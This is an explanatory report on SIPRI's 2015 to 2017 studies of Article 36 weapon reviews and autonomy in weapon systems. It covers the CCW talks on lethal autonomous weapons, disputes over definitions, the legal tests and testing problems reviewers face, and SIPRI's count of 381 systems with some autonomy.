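# SIPRI's studies of weapon reviews and autonomy in weapon systems, 2015 to 2017

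## The Geneva talks and the questions SIPRI set out to answer

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966, studies conflict, arms control and disarmament from open sources. Between 2015 and 2017 it published two main studies of autonomy in weapons, both led by Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist on its staff. The institute defined autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with the environment. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin (2015) asked how a state can tell whether a weapon with that ability is lawful to use. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) asked what existing weapons can do by themselves, how the technology works, what drives or slows its spread, and where the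 innovation comes from.

Both studies were meant mainly for diplomats. Governments had put lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) on the agenda of a treaty body in Geneva in 2013, and delegations generally admitted that they were still learning what the subject involved.

### The talks up to 2017

The treaty is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which deals with weapons that may injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. States add a separate protocol to it for each kind of weapon they agree to ban or restrict. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by Davis and Verbruggen, lists five protocols as of 2017, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The 125 parties decide by consensus, so a few states can hold up a new protocol indefinitely. The parties took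 only two years to agree on a ban on blinding lasers, but Boulanin (2016) treats that case as an exception in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*.

Autonomous weapons reached the CCW after Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on them in 2013. *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), records that the parties responded by calling an informal meeting of experts for the following year. That meeting ran from 13 to 16 May 2014, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations. SIPRI's 2015 paper mistakenly puts it in April. According to the UNODA timeline, the second meeting ran from 13 to 17 April 2015 and the third from 11 to 15 April 2016. Outside experts gave presentations, delegations made statements,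 and the chair wrote up the proceedings on his own responsibility. The first two mandates required participants to discuss questions about emerging technologies in the area of LAWS but did not specify what the discussion should produce.

In December 2016 the parties set up a more formal body, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all of them, which was to meet for ten days in 2017 and submit a report. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2017) sets out this decision. The first session did not take place because some states had not paid their contributions and the UN's financial system required all the money for a meeting in advance. The GGE therefore met for only five of the ten days, from 13 to 17 November 2017, under Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador. It has continued to meet since, and its current mandate expires at the end of 2026, according to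 SIPRI (2025).

The Campaign wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using LAWS. Boulanin counted eight states clearly in favour in November 2015 and nine in March 2016. By October 2017 the figure in SIPRI's report, taken from the Campaign's own list, was 19, and Brazil, Iraq and Uganda had joined by the end of that year's talks. The supporters were still a minority, and they included none of the states that Boulanin classed as established military powers.

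Boulanin's March 2016 paper sorts the remaining states that had taken a recognizable position into three groups. Eighteen, including Austria, Germany, Japan and South Africa, welcomed "meaningful human control" as a framework for discussion. The phrase came from a British NGO and refers to a degree of human involvement in the use of force that nobody had yet defined. Australia, Canada, France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States saw military value in autonomy and did not want to hurry. China, India and Russia also saw military value in it but feared an arms race that would widen the American lead. Most of the CCW's members did not fit firmly into any group. By then, only 65 states had said anything on the subject, and the talks had taken up nine days over two years.

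By the end of the November 2017 session, a majority of states wanted to start working on concrete political or legal responses. A small number, most notably Russia and the United States, thought it was too early. Experts and states widely agreed that humans must keep some form of control over weapons, especially over selecting and engaging targets, but they did not agree on what that control consists of. The group's main practical recommendation was to meet for another ten days in 2018.

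### Article 36 and the rules on attacks

Most delegations could accept that states should not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with existing law. This drew attention to a legal duty that many states had neglected. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, applies whenever a party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon that is new to it, or a new "means or method of warfare". The party must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state.

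The Protocol leaves the key terms undefined. Boulanin follows a reading in which a means of warfare is non-weapon equipment that adds to a force's offensive capability, such as a surveillance system whose data is used in targeting. A method is how a force expects to use the equipment. A state need only examine normal or expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. The article also gives no instructions for carrying out the check, usually called an Article 36 review or weapon review, and no international body oversees it. According to Boulanin, the vast majority of states had no procedure for it.

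At the 2015 meeting, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United States and other supporters of reviews described them as the only instrument able to keep autonomous weapons within the law. The NGOs in the Campaign suspected an evasion, because a review can establish whether a weapon is legal, but they wanted states to discuss whether anyone should delegate the decision to kill to a machine. China and India worried that, because each state reviews its own weapons in private, two states might interpret the same law differently without anyone knowing.

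The three rules of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) that govern attacks matter most for an autonomous weapon.

- **Distinction** means attacking only lawful targets. A gunner may fire at an enemy tank but not at a bus full of commuters, and not at the tank's crew once they have climbed out and surrendered.
- **Proportionality** applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Flattening an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof would ordinarily fail this test.
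- **Precaution** obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low. If a commander knows that the market next to an arms depot empties at dusk, and nothing is lost by waiting, the strike should wait until dusk.

All three depend on information that can go out of date. An attack that was lawful when a commander approved it can become unlawful ten minutes later because a school party has walked into the square. A person watching the square can call off the attack. If the weapon itself determines when to strike, someone has to work out beforehand whether it could detect the change and respond correctly, which is a large part of why such weapons are hard to review.

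### In, on and out of the loop

Weapons differ in how much a human can still do after launch. Participants in the Geneva talks described these differences with borrowed terms that refer to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon may find a target and line it up, but a person has to approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after activation, and nobody can intervene. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign, had used these categories in a 2012 report, and Boulanin and Verbruggen use them too.

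The boundaries between these modes are not firm, because some systems can switch between them depending on the mission, the surroundings and the rules their operators work under. An aircraft may also be able to fly itself home when it loses its radio link, yet be unable to release a weapon without a command. People worry mainly about the release of weapons, and calling the whole aircraft "autonomous" or "not autonomous" does little to describe that function. Partly for this reason, SIPRI chose to judge autonomy function by function.

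### Why definitions blocked the talks

A ban or any other rule on autonomous weapons needs a definition of what it covers. The governments and organizations in Geneva defined autonomous weapons so differently that they disagreed about whether any existed.

The British definition came from a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, *JDN 2/11*. An automated system follows a predefined set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can choose its own course of action to bring about a desired result. The note describes such systems as "in effect, self-aware", with a grasp of the situation equal to a human's. Technology had not reached that level, and the note concludes that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development was autonomous. This conclusion covered only unmanned aircraft,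 a class from which the note excludes smart bombs and missiles. Boulanin applied the same test to weapons in general and also concluded that no autonomous weapon yet existed.

The American definition, in a Department of Defense directive of November 2012, is much easier to meet. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. The directive expressly includes weapons that a human "on the loop" supervises and can override. Like the directive, the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) depends on what the weapon does rather than on whether it understands anything. It covers any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention.

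Whether some existing weapons counted as autonomous depended on which definition was used. The usual examples in the talks were Phalanx, an American gun system that defends ships against incoming missiles, and Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that needs no guidance after firing. A British diplomat could regard Brimstone as automated, while under the ICRC's definition it could count as an autonomous weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons would have removed no existing weapons under the British definition, but under the ICRC's it might have covered equipment that armed forces had relied on for years, unless the drafters wrote in exceptions.

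The gap also made it hard to judge how much a state's pledge meant. Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all told the CCW that they were not developing LAWS. When Britain updated its doctrine in 2017, it repeated the pledge, kept a definition that required a system to understand intent, and conceded for the first time that other states defined the term differently. Article 36, the NGO that had coined "meaningful human control" and was named after the treaty provision, responded in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. It argued that Britain had pledged not to build something nobody could build, which left it free to develop weapons in which computers repeatedly choose the targets. This criticism of the pledge seems fair, though the doctrine also committed Britain to human control and oversight of its weapons, without specifying how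 much.

The delegations could not agree on whether to try to define autonomous weapon systems. At the 2014 meeting France called a definition "difficult and premature" and the United States thought it imprudent, if not impossible, both because the talks concerned future technology. China replied, in effect, that a discussion without a definition would make no progress. Britain and the United States, the only two countries with published policies on the subject, did not present their own definitions at the informal meetings. France and Germany wanted a clear distinction between "automated" and "autonomous", which would have excluded existing systems such as Phalanx from the discussion. Sweden saw a continuum between the two, with no dividing line.

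By 2015 the argument had shifted to whether the question was a technical one. France proposed predictability as the test, because an autonomous system works in open, changing surroundings and its operator cannot always foresee what it will do. The ICRC suggested looking at the functions that caused concern instead of the general label, while the Dutch, Irish and Swiss delegations preferred to start from human control. In November 2017 Gill steered the GGE away from definitions. Many states proposed a working definition anyway, but the attempt failed because states disagreed on whether it should include weapons already deployed, whether it should cover defensive systems as well as offensive ones, and whether it should separate fully autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones.

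SIPRI's mapping project was a response to this confusion. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the project's first working paper, promised delegates a "reality check". The project was based on the assumption that efforts to monitor or control LAWS would be premature until people better understood the technology and its present uses. That premise is reasonable for a research institute, but it was not neutral in 2016, because it matched the view of the many governments that wanted more time and was hard to reconcile with the Campaign's case for banning the weapons before they arrived.

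### The publications and who paid for them

SIPRI published its paper on weapon reviews in November 2015, after an expert seminar in Stockholm that September. It launched the mapping project in February 2016 and published two working papers that December, the primer on autonomy and *Mapping the Innovation Ecosystem Driving the Advance of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2016), which covers where the relevant research takes place. The project's full report followed in November 2017, the month of the first GGE session. Two sequels to the 2015 paper appeared in December 2017, a compendium of nine countries' review procedures (SIPRI, 2017) and a report by Boulanin and Verbruggen on reviewing weapons based on emerging technologies.

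Germany's foreign ministry paid for the 2015 seminar and supported the research around it. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland joined it in supporting the mapping study. All four governments took part in the talks that the studies were meant to inform, and a German ambassador chaired the informal meetings of 2015 and 2016. According to Boulanin's survey of the debate, all four welcomed meaningful human control as a framework and doubted that LAWS could ever comply with the rules on attacks, but did not go as far as supporting a ban. Germany, Sweden and Switzerland had also suggested that states share their experience of weapon reviews, which is the 2015 paper's main recommendation.

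The authors take sole responsibility for their views in both studies, and the 2015 paper adds that the German ministry and the seminar's participants do not necessarily share them. The overlap is not evidence that the funders steered the findings. States outside this group, including the United States, also wanted more exchange on reviews, and SIPRI could easily have reached the same recommendation unprompted after hearing officials compare their procedures for two days.

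## How a weapon review works and where autonomy makes it harder

SIPRI's 2015 paper is based on a closed seminar held in Stockholm on 29 and 30 September 2015. Officials from France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States compared their weapon reviews, with help from experts at the ICRC, SIPRI and three Swedish institutions. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants could use what they heard but could not say who had said it. Boulanin presents the paper as his own takeaways, so readers cannot trace a point to a particular government. Five of the six states had established review procedures, which he describes in an annex. Officials from such states could explain in detail how reviews work but were less able to explain why most states do not conduct any.

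### The three steps of the legal test

Boulanin divides the legal assessment into three steps, following a 2006 ICRC guide. Suppose the weapon under review is a loitering weapon, an expendable aircraft that waits over an area, finds a target and dives onto it. This one homes in on air-defence radar signals, carries an ordinary explosive warhead and attacks without an operator's approval. It cannot detect people on the ground.

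The reviewers first check whether a treaty or a rule of customary law (law that arises from the consistent practice of states) bans or restricts the weapon. The answer can differ between states. If the weapon scattered small bomblets, for example, a party to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions would have to reject it, whereas American policy treats cluster munitions as legitimate. With a single warhead, the radar-hunting weapon falls under no specific ban.

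The second step applies the general rules, which prohibit weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, and weapons likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. The radar-hunting weapon would probably pass, since its warhead causes no worse injuries than an ordinary shell and it aims at a particular kind of military object. But for autonomous weapons, Boulanin adds the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution in attacks. The weapon may be able to distinguish a military radar from a civilian one by its signal, but it cannot detect a family living beside the radar. It therefore has no basis for assessing whether the harm would be excessive, or for calling off the attack if people arrive.

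Not every reviewing state gives the rules on attacks this role. According to the American entry in the compendium of national procedures that SIPRI published in December 2017, targeting issues generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because lawyers may need the facts of a particular operation to resolve them. This is convincing for a rifle, since the soldier applies the rules when firing. Boulanin points out that with an automated weapon, the soldier's compliance depends mainly on how well the system functions. If the weapon cannot be recalled, a reviewer who defers the targeting rules leaves them to a commander who has no control after launch. Boulanin's approach seems better for such weapons, though the American one allows reviewers to advise on training and rules of engagement.

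In the third step, if no treaty or customary rule settles the question, reviewers turn to the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and now appears in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I. In cases that existing agreements do not cover, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers read the clause as a test that a new weapon can fail, and others as guidance on how the law should develop. Human Rights Watch wanted reviewers to recognize that many people find fully autonomous weapons unacceptable under the clause. The American lawyer Michael Schmitt, whom Boulanin cites for the opposing view, would judge such weapons case by case.

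Reviewers seem to make little separate use of the clause. According to SIPRI's compendium, Belgian reviewers keep it in mind but do not consider it separately, New Zealand's do not specifically consider it, and none of the three questions American reviewers generally ask covers it. The clause would be unlikely to stop the radar-hunting weapon, whose target is a machine, but a weapon that selected people would be harder to defend.

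### The checklist and the possible outcomes

Boulanin turns these tests into a checklist for weapons with automated or autonomous features. Reviewers first ask whether the weapon can comply with the law in normal use. If it can follow the rules on attacks by itself, they also ask how far automation improves on existing weapons. For a weapon that selects and fires at targets by itself, they also ask whether its use could violate the target's right to life or dignity, whether it would offend the public conscience, and whether it could leave nobody responsible for an unlawful killing. If the system did something unforeseen, the programmers, the manufacturer and the commander might each have grounds to deny responsibility.

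The human rights questions matter partly because soldiers on peacekeeping missions sometimes do police work, which is why Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom see value in considering human rights law. Police officers have to consider alternatives to lethal force, such as negotiation or arrest, and the radar-hunting weapon provides no such alternatives.

The last question on the checklist is whether future law is likely to ban or restrict the weapon. A "yes" would not make the weapon unlawful today, but it might keep a government from buying something it would soon have to scrap.

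A review can end in approval, rejection or approval with conditions. According to the Dutch entry in SIPRI's compendium, reviewers have approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. Reviewers also warn the requesting service early when the answer will be negative, so it can withdraw the request or propose something else. A count of formal rejections would therefore understate how often Dutch reviews stop a weapon. For automated targeting, Boulanin suggests limits on how long the weapon may operate, in what surroundings, and whether it may attack equipment or people. Armed forces can write these limits into their rules of engagement and training.

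The radar-hunting weapon would probably receive conditional approval. The conditions might confine it to open desert, limit its search to thirty minutes, restrict it to certain air-defence radars and require a surveillance flight shortly before launch. Because the weapon would still be unable to detect civilians, the commander would have to establish beforehand that none were likely to be in the search area, and could not use the weapon where that was impossible. The commander would need another way to attack a mobile radar parked beside a clinic.

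### Can people settle proportionality in advance?

According to Boulanin, some weapons in 2015 could distinguish simple types of target, such as tanks, radars or missiles, but none could weigh military advantage against expected civilian harm. He thought it debatable whether any ever would. Automated sentry guns, sensor-fused munitions and landmines were lawful only in certain circumstances, usually simple surroundings where civilians were unlikely to be present.

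People could instead do the weighing beforehand. Planners might decide that destroying a certain type of radar justifies a risk to at most two civilians, and program that number as a limit. A weapon with good enough sensors would then only have to count people and compare the count with the limit. Better technology could make the counting reliable, but the right limit depends on the military value of destroying the radar, which changes during the battle. That value is high when friendly aircraft are about to pass within the radar's range. Once they have landed, destroying it may bring almost no advantage, and two civilian deaths could be excessive.

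This seems to mean that planners can settle proportionality in advance for a short attack in a place they know well. The longer the weapon searches and the larger the area, the more they have to guess. Limits on time and place therefore help keep civilians away from the attack and also keep the planners' estimate of the military advantage from becoming outdated.

### Why testing is the hard part

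A review assumes that the reviewers know how the weapon will behave, so they need the manufacturer's documentation, an account of how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, and independent test results. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its purpose. The radar-hunting weapon could pass verification by recognizing every signal in its library, yet fail validation because some civilian radars emit the same signals.

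Testers have to examine the sensors and the software separately, and then the system as a whole. Boulanin notes that complex software runs to millions of lines of code, which makes it extremely difficult for a reviewer to check all its functions after it is written. Sometimes a dedicated team of engineers has to test it while others are still writing it. Many weapons also depend on satellites, ground radars and other systems, any of which may fail. For example, ten linked components that each either work or fail can be in 1,024 different combinations, even without varying the weather, the terrain or the enemy's behaviour.

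The tests must cover more than targeting, because a programming error or a cyberattack that disabled the flight controls could crash a loitering weapon into a populated area even if its target recognition worked. Where an operator has to approve each attack, testers also need to study the operator, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. This tendency, known as automation bias, can make human approval a formality.

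No finite set of tests can cover everything that might happen in a war. Software is built on its designers' assumptions about the world, and it can react unexpectedly to events they left out. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018) summarizes a SIPRI event in Geneva in April 2018, where Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said autonomous technology works only within a "design space", the conditions its designers intended for it, and soon becomes unpredictable outside them. He considered perfect predictability impossible for autonomous weapons, but still wanted extensive testing and competent operators.

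Testing is even harder for systems that keep learning after deployment, because the version in the field may no longer behave like the one that passed the tests. Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded in 2017 that developers needed new validation and verification procedures for systems that adapt or learn. The use of machine learning in weapons was still experimental at the time, largely because its results were hard to predict. The office of the US Air Force's chief scientist had already written in *Technology Horizons* (2011), which Boulanin quotes, that engineers could build highly autonomous systems, but that nobody could certify more than relatively low levels of autonomy without suitable methods of validation and verification.

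#### Is 80 per cent enough?

Even a good test gives only a success rate, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. Boulanin asks whether identifying the correct target 80 per cent of the time would be enough, and answers that it depends on the weapon's intended use, the type of target, the expected effect and the surroundings.

A single percentage is a reasonable measure of performance, but it can hide the error that matters most. If the radar-hunting weapon recognizes 80 per cent of enemy radars and flies past the others, the result is mostly wasted ammunition. How often it mistakes something else for an enemy radar matters more legally. For example, if an area had 10 enemy radars and 1,000 civilian transmitters, a weapon that recognized 80 per cent of the radars and misidentified 1 per cent of the transmitters would, on average, pick out 8 radars and 10 civilian transmitters. The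 same weapon would misidentify no civilian transmitters in a desert that had none.

It also takes a lot of testing to show that an error is rare. Suppose the weapon completes 300 trials without a mistake, and that the trials are independent and representative of real use. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which equals 5 per cent when $p$ is about 1 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, then, the error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 trials without a mistake. Trials are rarely so representative, especially of use against an enemy who is trying to fool the sensors, and a substantial change to the software may make the earlier results unreliable.

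#### Cost and secrecy

Few states can afford this much testing, and those that buy their weapons ready-made may also lack the expertise. Boulanin suggests letting the manufacturer run the tests under agreed conditions, as the United States does with a military adviser present, and supplementing them with computer simulations. Simulations make thousands of trials affordable, but like the weapon's own software, they depend on how well someone has modelled the world. States could also pool their test results, but they may hesitate because the results could reveal sensitive technical details or expose them to liability. They are also likely to keep the code of autonomous weapons highly classified.

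Some review procedures are also poorly suited to autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI's compendium, Dutch reviewers do not usually treat reliability as part of the legal review, because the procurement process already covers it. This makes sense for a gun that sometimes jams, but when a weapon chooses its own targets, a reliability problem can be a legal problem, so the lawyers need the reliability figures.

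Boulanin ends his discussion of testing with five elements of best practice. States should start a review as early as possible, continue it until the weapon is in service and keep a written record. They should involve legal, operational, medical and technical experts, give the lawyers some technical training and teach engineers what the law requires. They should examine the evidence and test the weapon, with allies if possible. Where automation supports targeting, they should assess how the system performs and restrict its use accordingly. Much of this is sound advice for reviewing any weapon, and practitioners had already recommended starting early, involving a mix of experts and testing the weapon. Only the advice on targeting is specific to autonomy, and it does not specify how much testing is enough.

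### Which states conduct reviews, and how

Boulanin reports that only 12 to 15 of the 174 states party to Additional Protocol I in 2015, or 7 to 9 per cent, were known to have a review mechanism. In SIPRI's statement launching the paper, Boulanin gave the looser figure of "fewer than 20". Both figures count only the mechanisms that outsiders know about. Article 36 does not require a standing committee, so some governments may review weapons informally or without telling anyone. But so many states have no known mechanism that secrecy is unlikely to explain most cases.

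Boulanin suggests that some governments do not know about the duty to review weapons, that others lack money or lawyers, and that states without an arms industry may trust the seller's review. Relying on the seller's review is legally weak, because the buyer and seller may have accepted different treaties. The Dutch practice is a workable compromise. Dutch reviewers never treat a manufacturer's assurance of legality as enough, but they may rely on another government's assessment if that government substantiates it or has earned their trust.

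States that conduct reviews organize them very differently. Germany uses a steering group inside its defence ministry, led by the legal directorate with expertise from the directorates for policy, equipment, planning and operations. Sweden has had a separate delegation since 1974. The government chooses its members, but the delegation is independent. It reviews two or three weapons a year and reports to the government annually, and the public can request any of its unclassified documents. The German group is closer to procurement and can intervene in it. The Swedish delegation is further removed from the people who want the weapon, but it still depends on them to request a review and provide the test results.

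SIPRI's 2015 paper dates the German group to March 2005 and calls its findings non-binding recommendations, but the SIPRI compendium dates the group to March 2015 and describes its findings as binding unless overruled. The later date is probably correct, since the compendium draws on answers from the authorities. A regulation of June 2016 may explain the change in the findings' status.

The compendium extended the 2015 annex from five countries to nine, using a questionnaire. France, which had attended the Stockholm seminar, appears in neither.

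| State | Who conducts the review | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Commission in the defence ministry | Advice, usually followed |
| Germany | Steering group in the defence ministry | Binding unless overruled |
| Netherlands | Working group and advisory commission | Binding once the minister decides |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | Binding, with no appeal |
| Norway | Committee under the Chief of Defence | Advice with significant weight |
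| Sweden | Independent delegation | Advice, open to appeal |
| Switzerland | Law of Armed Conflict Section in the defence ministry | Purchase requires a positive finding |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence ministry doctrine centre | Formal written legal advice |
| United States | Lawyers in each military department | Legal opinion, required by policy |

This variety is encouraging for a government setting up its first review, because a small state can start with one legal office. The compendium is less helpful on autonomy. Only the American entry describes a special procedure for it, a policy review in addition to the legal one. Three senior defence officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

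The companion report, *Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), followed a September 2017 conference that SIPRI held with the Swedish, Dutch and Canadian governments for 75 officials and outside experts. The report compares cyberwarfare, artificial intelligence and robotics, and human enhancement, and finds that military uses of all three raise similar problems for reviewers despite their technical differences. A state that learned to review adaptive software could therefore use some of the same skills on a cyber weapon.

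### Review practice since then

There is little sign that many more states now conduct reviews. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, repeats a 2019 article's figure of "fewer than 20". The report of a 2024 expert meeting in Sydney, reproduced in part on the blog barnoldlaw (2024), describes the practice as "far from universal".

States that already conduct reviews now share more about them. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) mentions a 2015 forum where fourteen states compared their procedures. Australia has since convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that government experts presented their national practices at the most recent one, held in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025. Boulanin recommended this kind of exchange in 2015, but it has not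 yet led to a visible rise in the number of states that conduct reviews.

Current guidance covers machine learning more fully than SIPRI's 2015 paper did. Buchan warns that a system may perform well in tests even though its developers cannot explain why, so it is hard to know whether it will keep performing well. Its training data may be incomplete or biased, and an enemy may alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle. If the technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewers on these points, Buchan suggests limiting the system to defence or to stable surroundings, or requiring direct human control throughout. If these restrictions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may have to reject the system. He also favours reviewing software that only recommends targets, such as Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, even though people make the final decision.

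In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac of SIPRI and Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland compare acquiring some AI systems to buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing the product. A review at one or two fixed points in procurement can miss those changes. Companies often hold the performance data that reviewers need, and contracts or proprietary rights may prevent them from sharing it, so a government should plan for access early. Goussac and Liivoja also recommend examining what each of a system's functions does and whether international law regulates it, rather than arguing at length over whether the system is technically a "weapon".

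Specialists disagree about how often to repeat a review. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of an autonomous weapon across its whole life, including in service. Buchan thinks that Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. Making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but modifying defensive cyber software to pursue attackers into their own networks would. For a system that learns in the field, the two approaches may differ less than they seem, because someone has to keep monitoring the system to notice a material change.

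## What the 2017 study counted and found

Boulanin and Verbruggen spent a year looking for military systems with some autonomy and recorded 381. More than half were unarmed, and only 49 were known to be able to attack without direct human involvement.

### Judging autonomy by function

SIPRI judged autonomy function by function, so the researchers recorded what each system could do by itself in five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence (collecting and processing information), interoperability (working with other machines or with troops) and health management (refuelling itself or detecting its own faults).

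In all five areas the machinery follows the same cycle. Sensors collect data, software interprets it, a control program picks an action, and motors, fins or a weapon carry it out. The simplest control programs follow fixed rules. For example, a landmine explodes if the weight on it falls within a set range. More complex programs contain a model of the world and a goal expressed in numbers, and they compare possible actions by how well each serves the goal. The European Meteor air-to-air missile uses this method to find the quickest and most energy-efficient route to its target.

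The Meteor is far more sophisticated than the landmine, but it pursues a target fixed in advance, whereas the mine explodes under whoever steps on it. A weapon's sophistication is therefore a poor guide to how much of the attack decision people have handed over to it, which is a good reason to look at functions separately.

How hard a function is to automate depends mainly on how precisely a programmer can define the task and how predictable the surroundings are. In 2017, many drones could navigate by themselves because open sky has few obstacles and the physics of flight is well understood. Most ground robots could do so only in areas mapped beforehand, because places such as city streets are full of people whose movements nobody can model reliably.

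### Building the dataset

The researchers worked from open sources, including industry guides, company websites, news reports, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos. They looked for at least three independent sources on each system. For many systems they could not find or verify enough detail, so they graded the reliability of the information with a colour code. They concentrated on equipment deployed or under development in twelve large arms-producing countries: China, France, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The figures date from April 2017, and the researchers did not claim that the list was complete.

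A list compiled this way depends on what companies and governments choose to publicize. It will miss secret programmes and may miss features that sellers see little reason to advertise. The authors suspected, for example, that health management was more common than they could show, because sales brochures seldom mention it.

The 2017 study also left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles, torpedoes and sensor-fused munitions, because mapping those would have been a study in itself. This omission affects one of its main findings about offensive weapons.

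### What the 381 systems could do

Of the 381 systems, 175 were armed and 195 were unarmed. The researchers could not establish whether the other 11 were armed. The unarmed systems included surveillance drones and supply robots, which the researchers counted partly because someone might arm them later. Development was complete for 225 systems, still under way for 131, cancelled for 11, and of unknown status for 14.

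Mobility was the most common use of autonomy, found in 277 systems, 184 of them unarmed. Most of the systems that reportedly navigated by themselves followed a series of coordinates entered by an operator, and the authors doubted that this was truly autonomous. Autonomy supported intelligence in 56 systems, interoperability in 55 and health management in 42. A system can be counted under more than one use.

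Targeting came second, with 154 systems, but in many of these a person still made the decision to attack.

| Role of autonomy in targeting | Systems |
|---|---|
| Helps an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Helps an operator, but may also be able to attack by itself | 31 |
| Can attack without direct human involvement | 49 |
| Finds targets, but is not known to be armed | 24 |

The 49 systems make up about 13 per cent of the dataset. If all 31 unclear cases could also attack by themselves, the total would be 80, or 21 per cent. The dataset counts models rather than individual weapons, so a single entry can represent hundreds of guns on hundreds of ships. Some of the models were not in use anywhere. The 49 presumably include all 17 protection systems for armoured vehicles, since each was designed to fire by itself, but only seven were in service. But the dataset excludes guided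 munitions, so the true number of weapons able to choose their own targets was higher than it shows, by an unknown amount.

*Killer robots*, a briefing for the United Nations Association – UK (Donaldson, Carver and Allde, 2018), reported that SIPRI had identified "at least 381 autonomous systems developed for defence purposes". It added that 175 of these were in weapon systems, most of them remote-controlled drones. The wording is defensible, because engineers often call a machine autonomous if it can perform some task by itself, and the briefing did separate the armed systems from the rest. But it had already described killer robots as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so a reader could easily conclude that SIPRI had found 381 of those, or at least 175. The briefing did not mention SIPRI's figure of 49, which was the closest to its subject.

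### How automatic target recognition worked, and where it failed

These weapons found targets using automatic target recognition (ATR) software, which dates from the 1970s. The software compares sensor data with a library of stored signatures and reports a target when it finds a match. If several targets match, it ranks them by preset criteria. It cannot add new target types to the library after deployment.

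The signatures were usually simple. Tanks have a typical shape and height, submarines make characteristic sounds, and incoming missiles travel at high speed and may emit radio signals. Such signatures worked for large military objects in clear weather against an uncluttered background. The rate of false detections rose sharply in bad weather or cluttered surroundings.

Even when automatic target recognition (ATR) software matched a target correctly, it could not detect civilians nearby. It normally could not recognize that a soldier was surrendering either, although one South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, could reportedly recognize raised arms. ATR did distinguish between targets in a limited sense, because it ignored anything that did not match its library, but this falls well short of what the law on attacks requires.

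Better sensors would not have solved these problems. To train and test the software, developers needed examples of each target in many kinds of weather and terrain, but they lacked such examples for many targets, especially people. Armed forces often classified the data that did exist, so the companies and universities working on the software could not share it. Machine learning could have helped distinguish a tank from a school bus, but it had so far been used only in experiments because it was unpredictable.

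### The weapons that could attack by themselves

Air defence systems were by far the most widespread. At least 89 countries owned one, and 63 of those had more than one type. The idea dates from the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the American Mark 56. A modern ship's gun such as Phalanx uses radar to check whether an object is approaching, whether it is on course to hit the ship and how fast it is travelling. It engages only objects within a set range of speeds. An operator can require approval for each shot or let the system fire under supervision. The figure of 89 does not measure how often the countries that owned these systems let them fire by themselves.

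Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles, shooting down rockets and missiles at very short range. The crew can switch the system off but have no time to approve each shot. According to one estimate the authors cite, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away. The United States had never formally fielded such a system, partly because the explosive charges that destroy the missile could also hurt civilians or friendly troops nearby.

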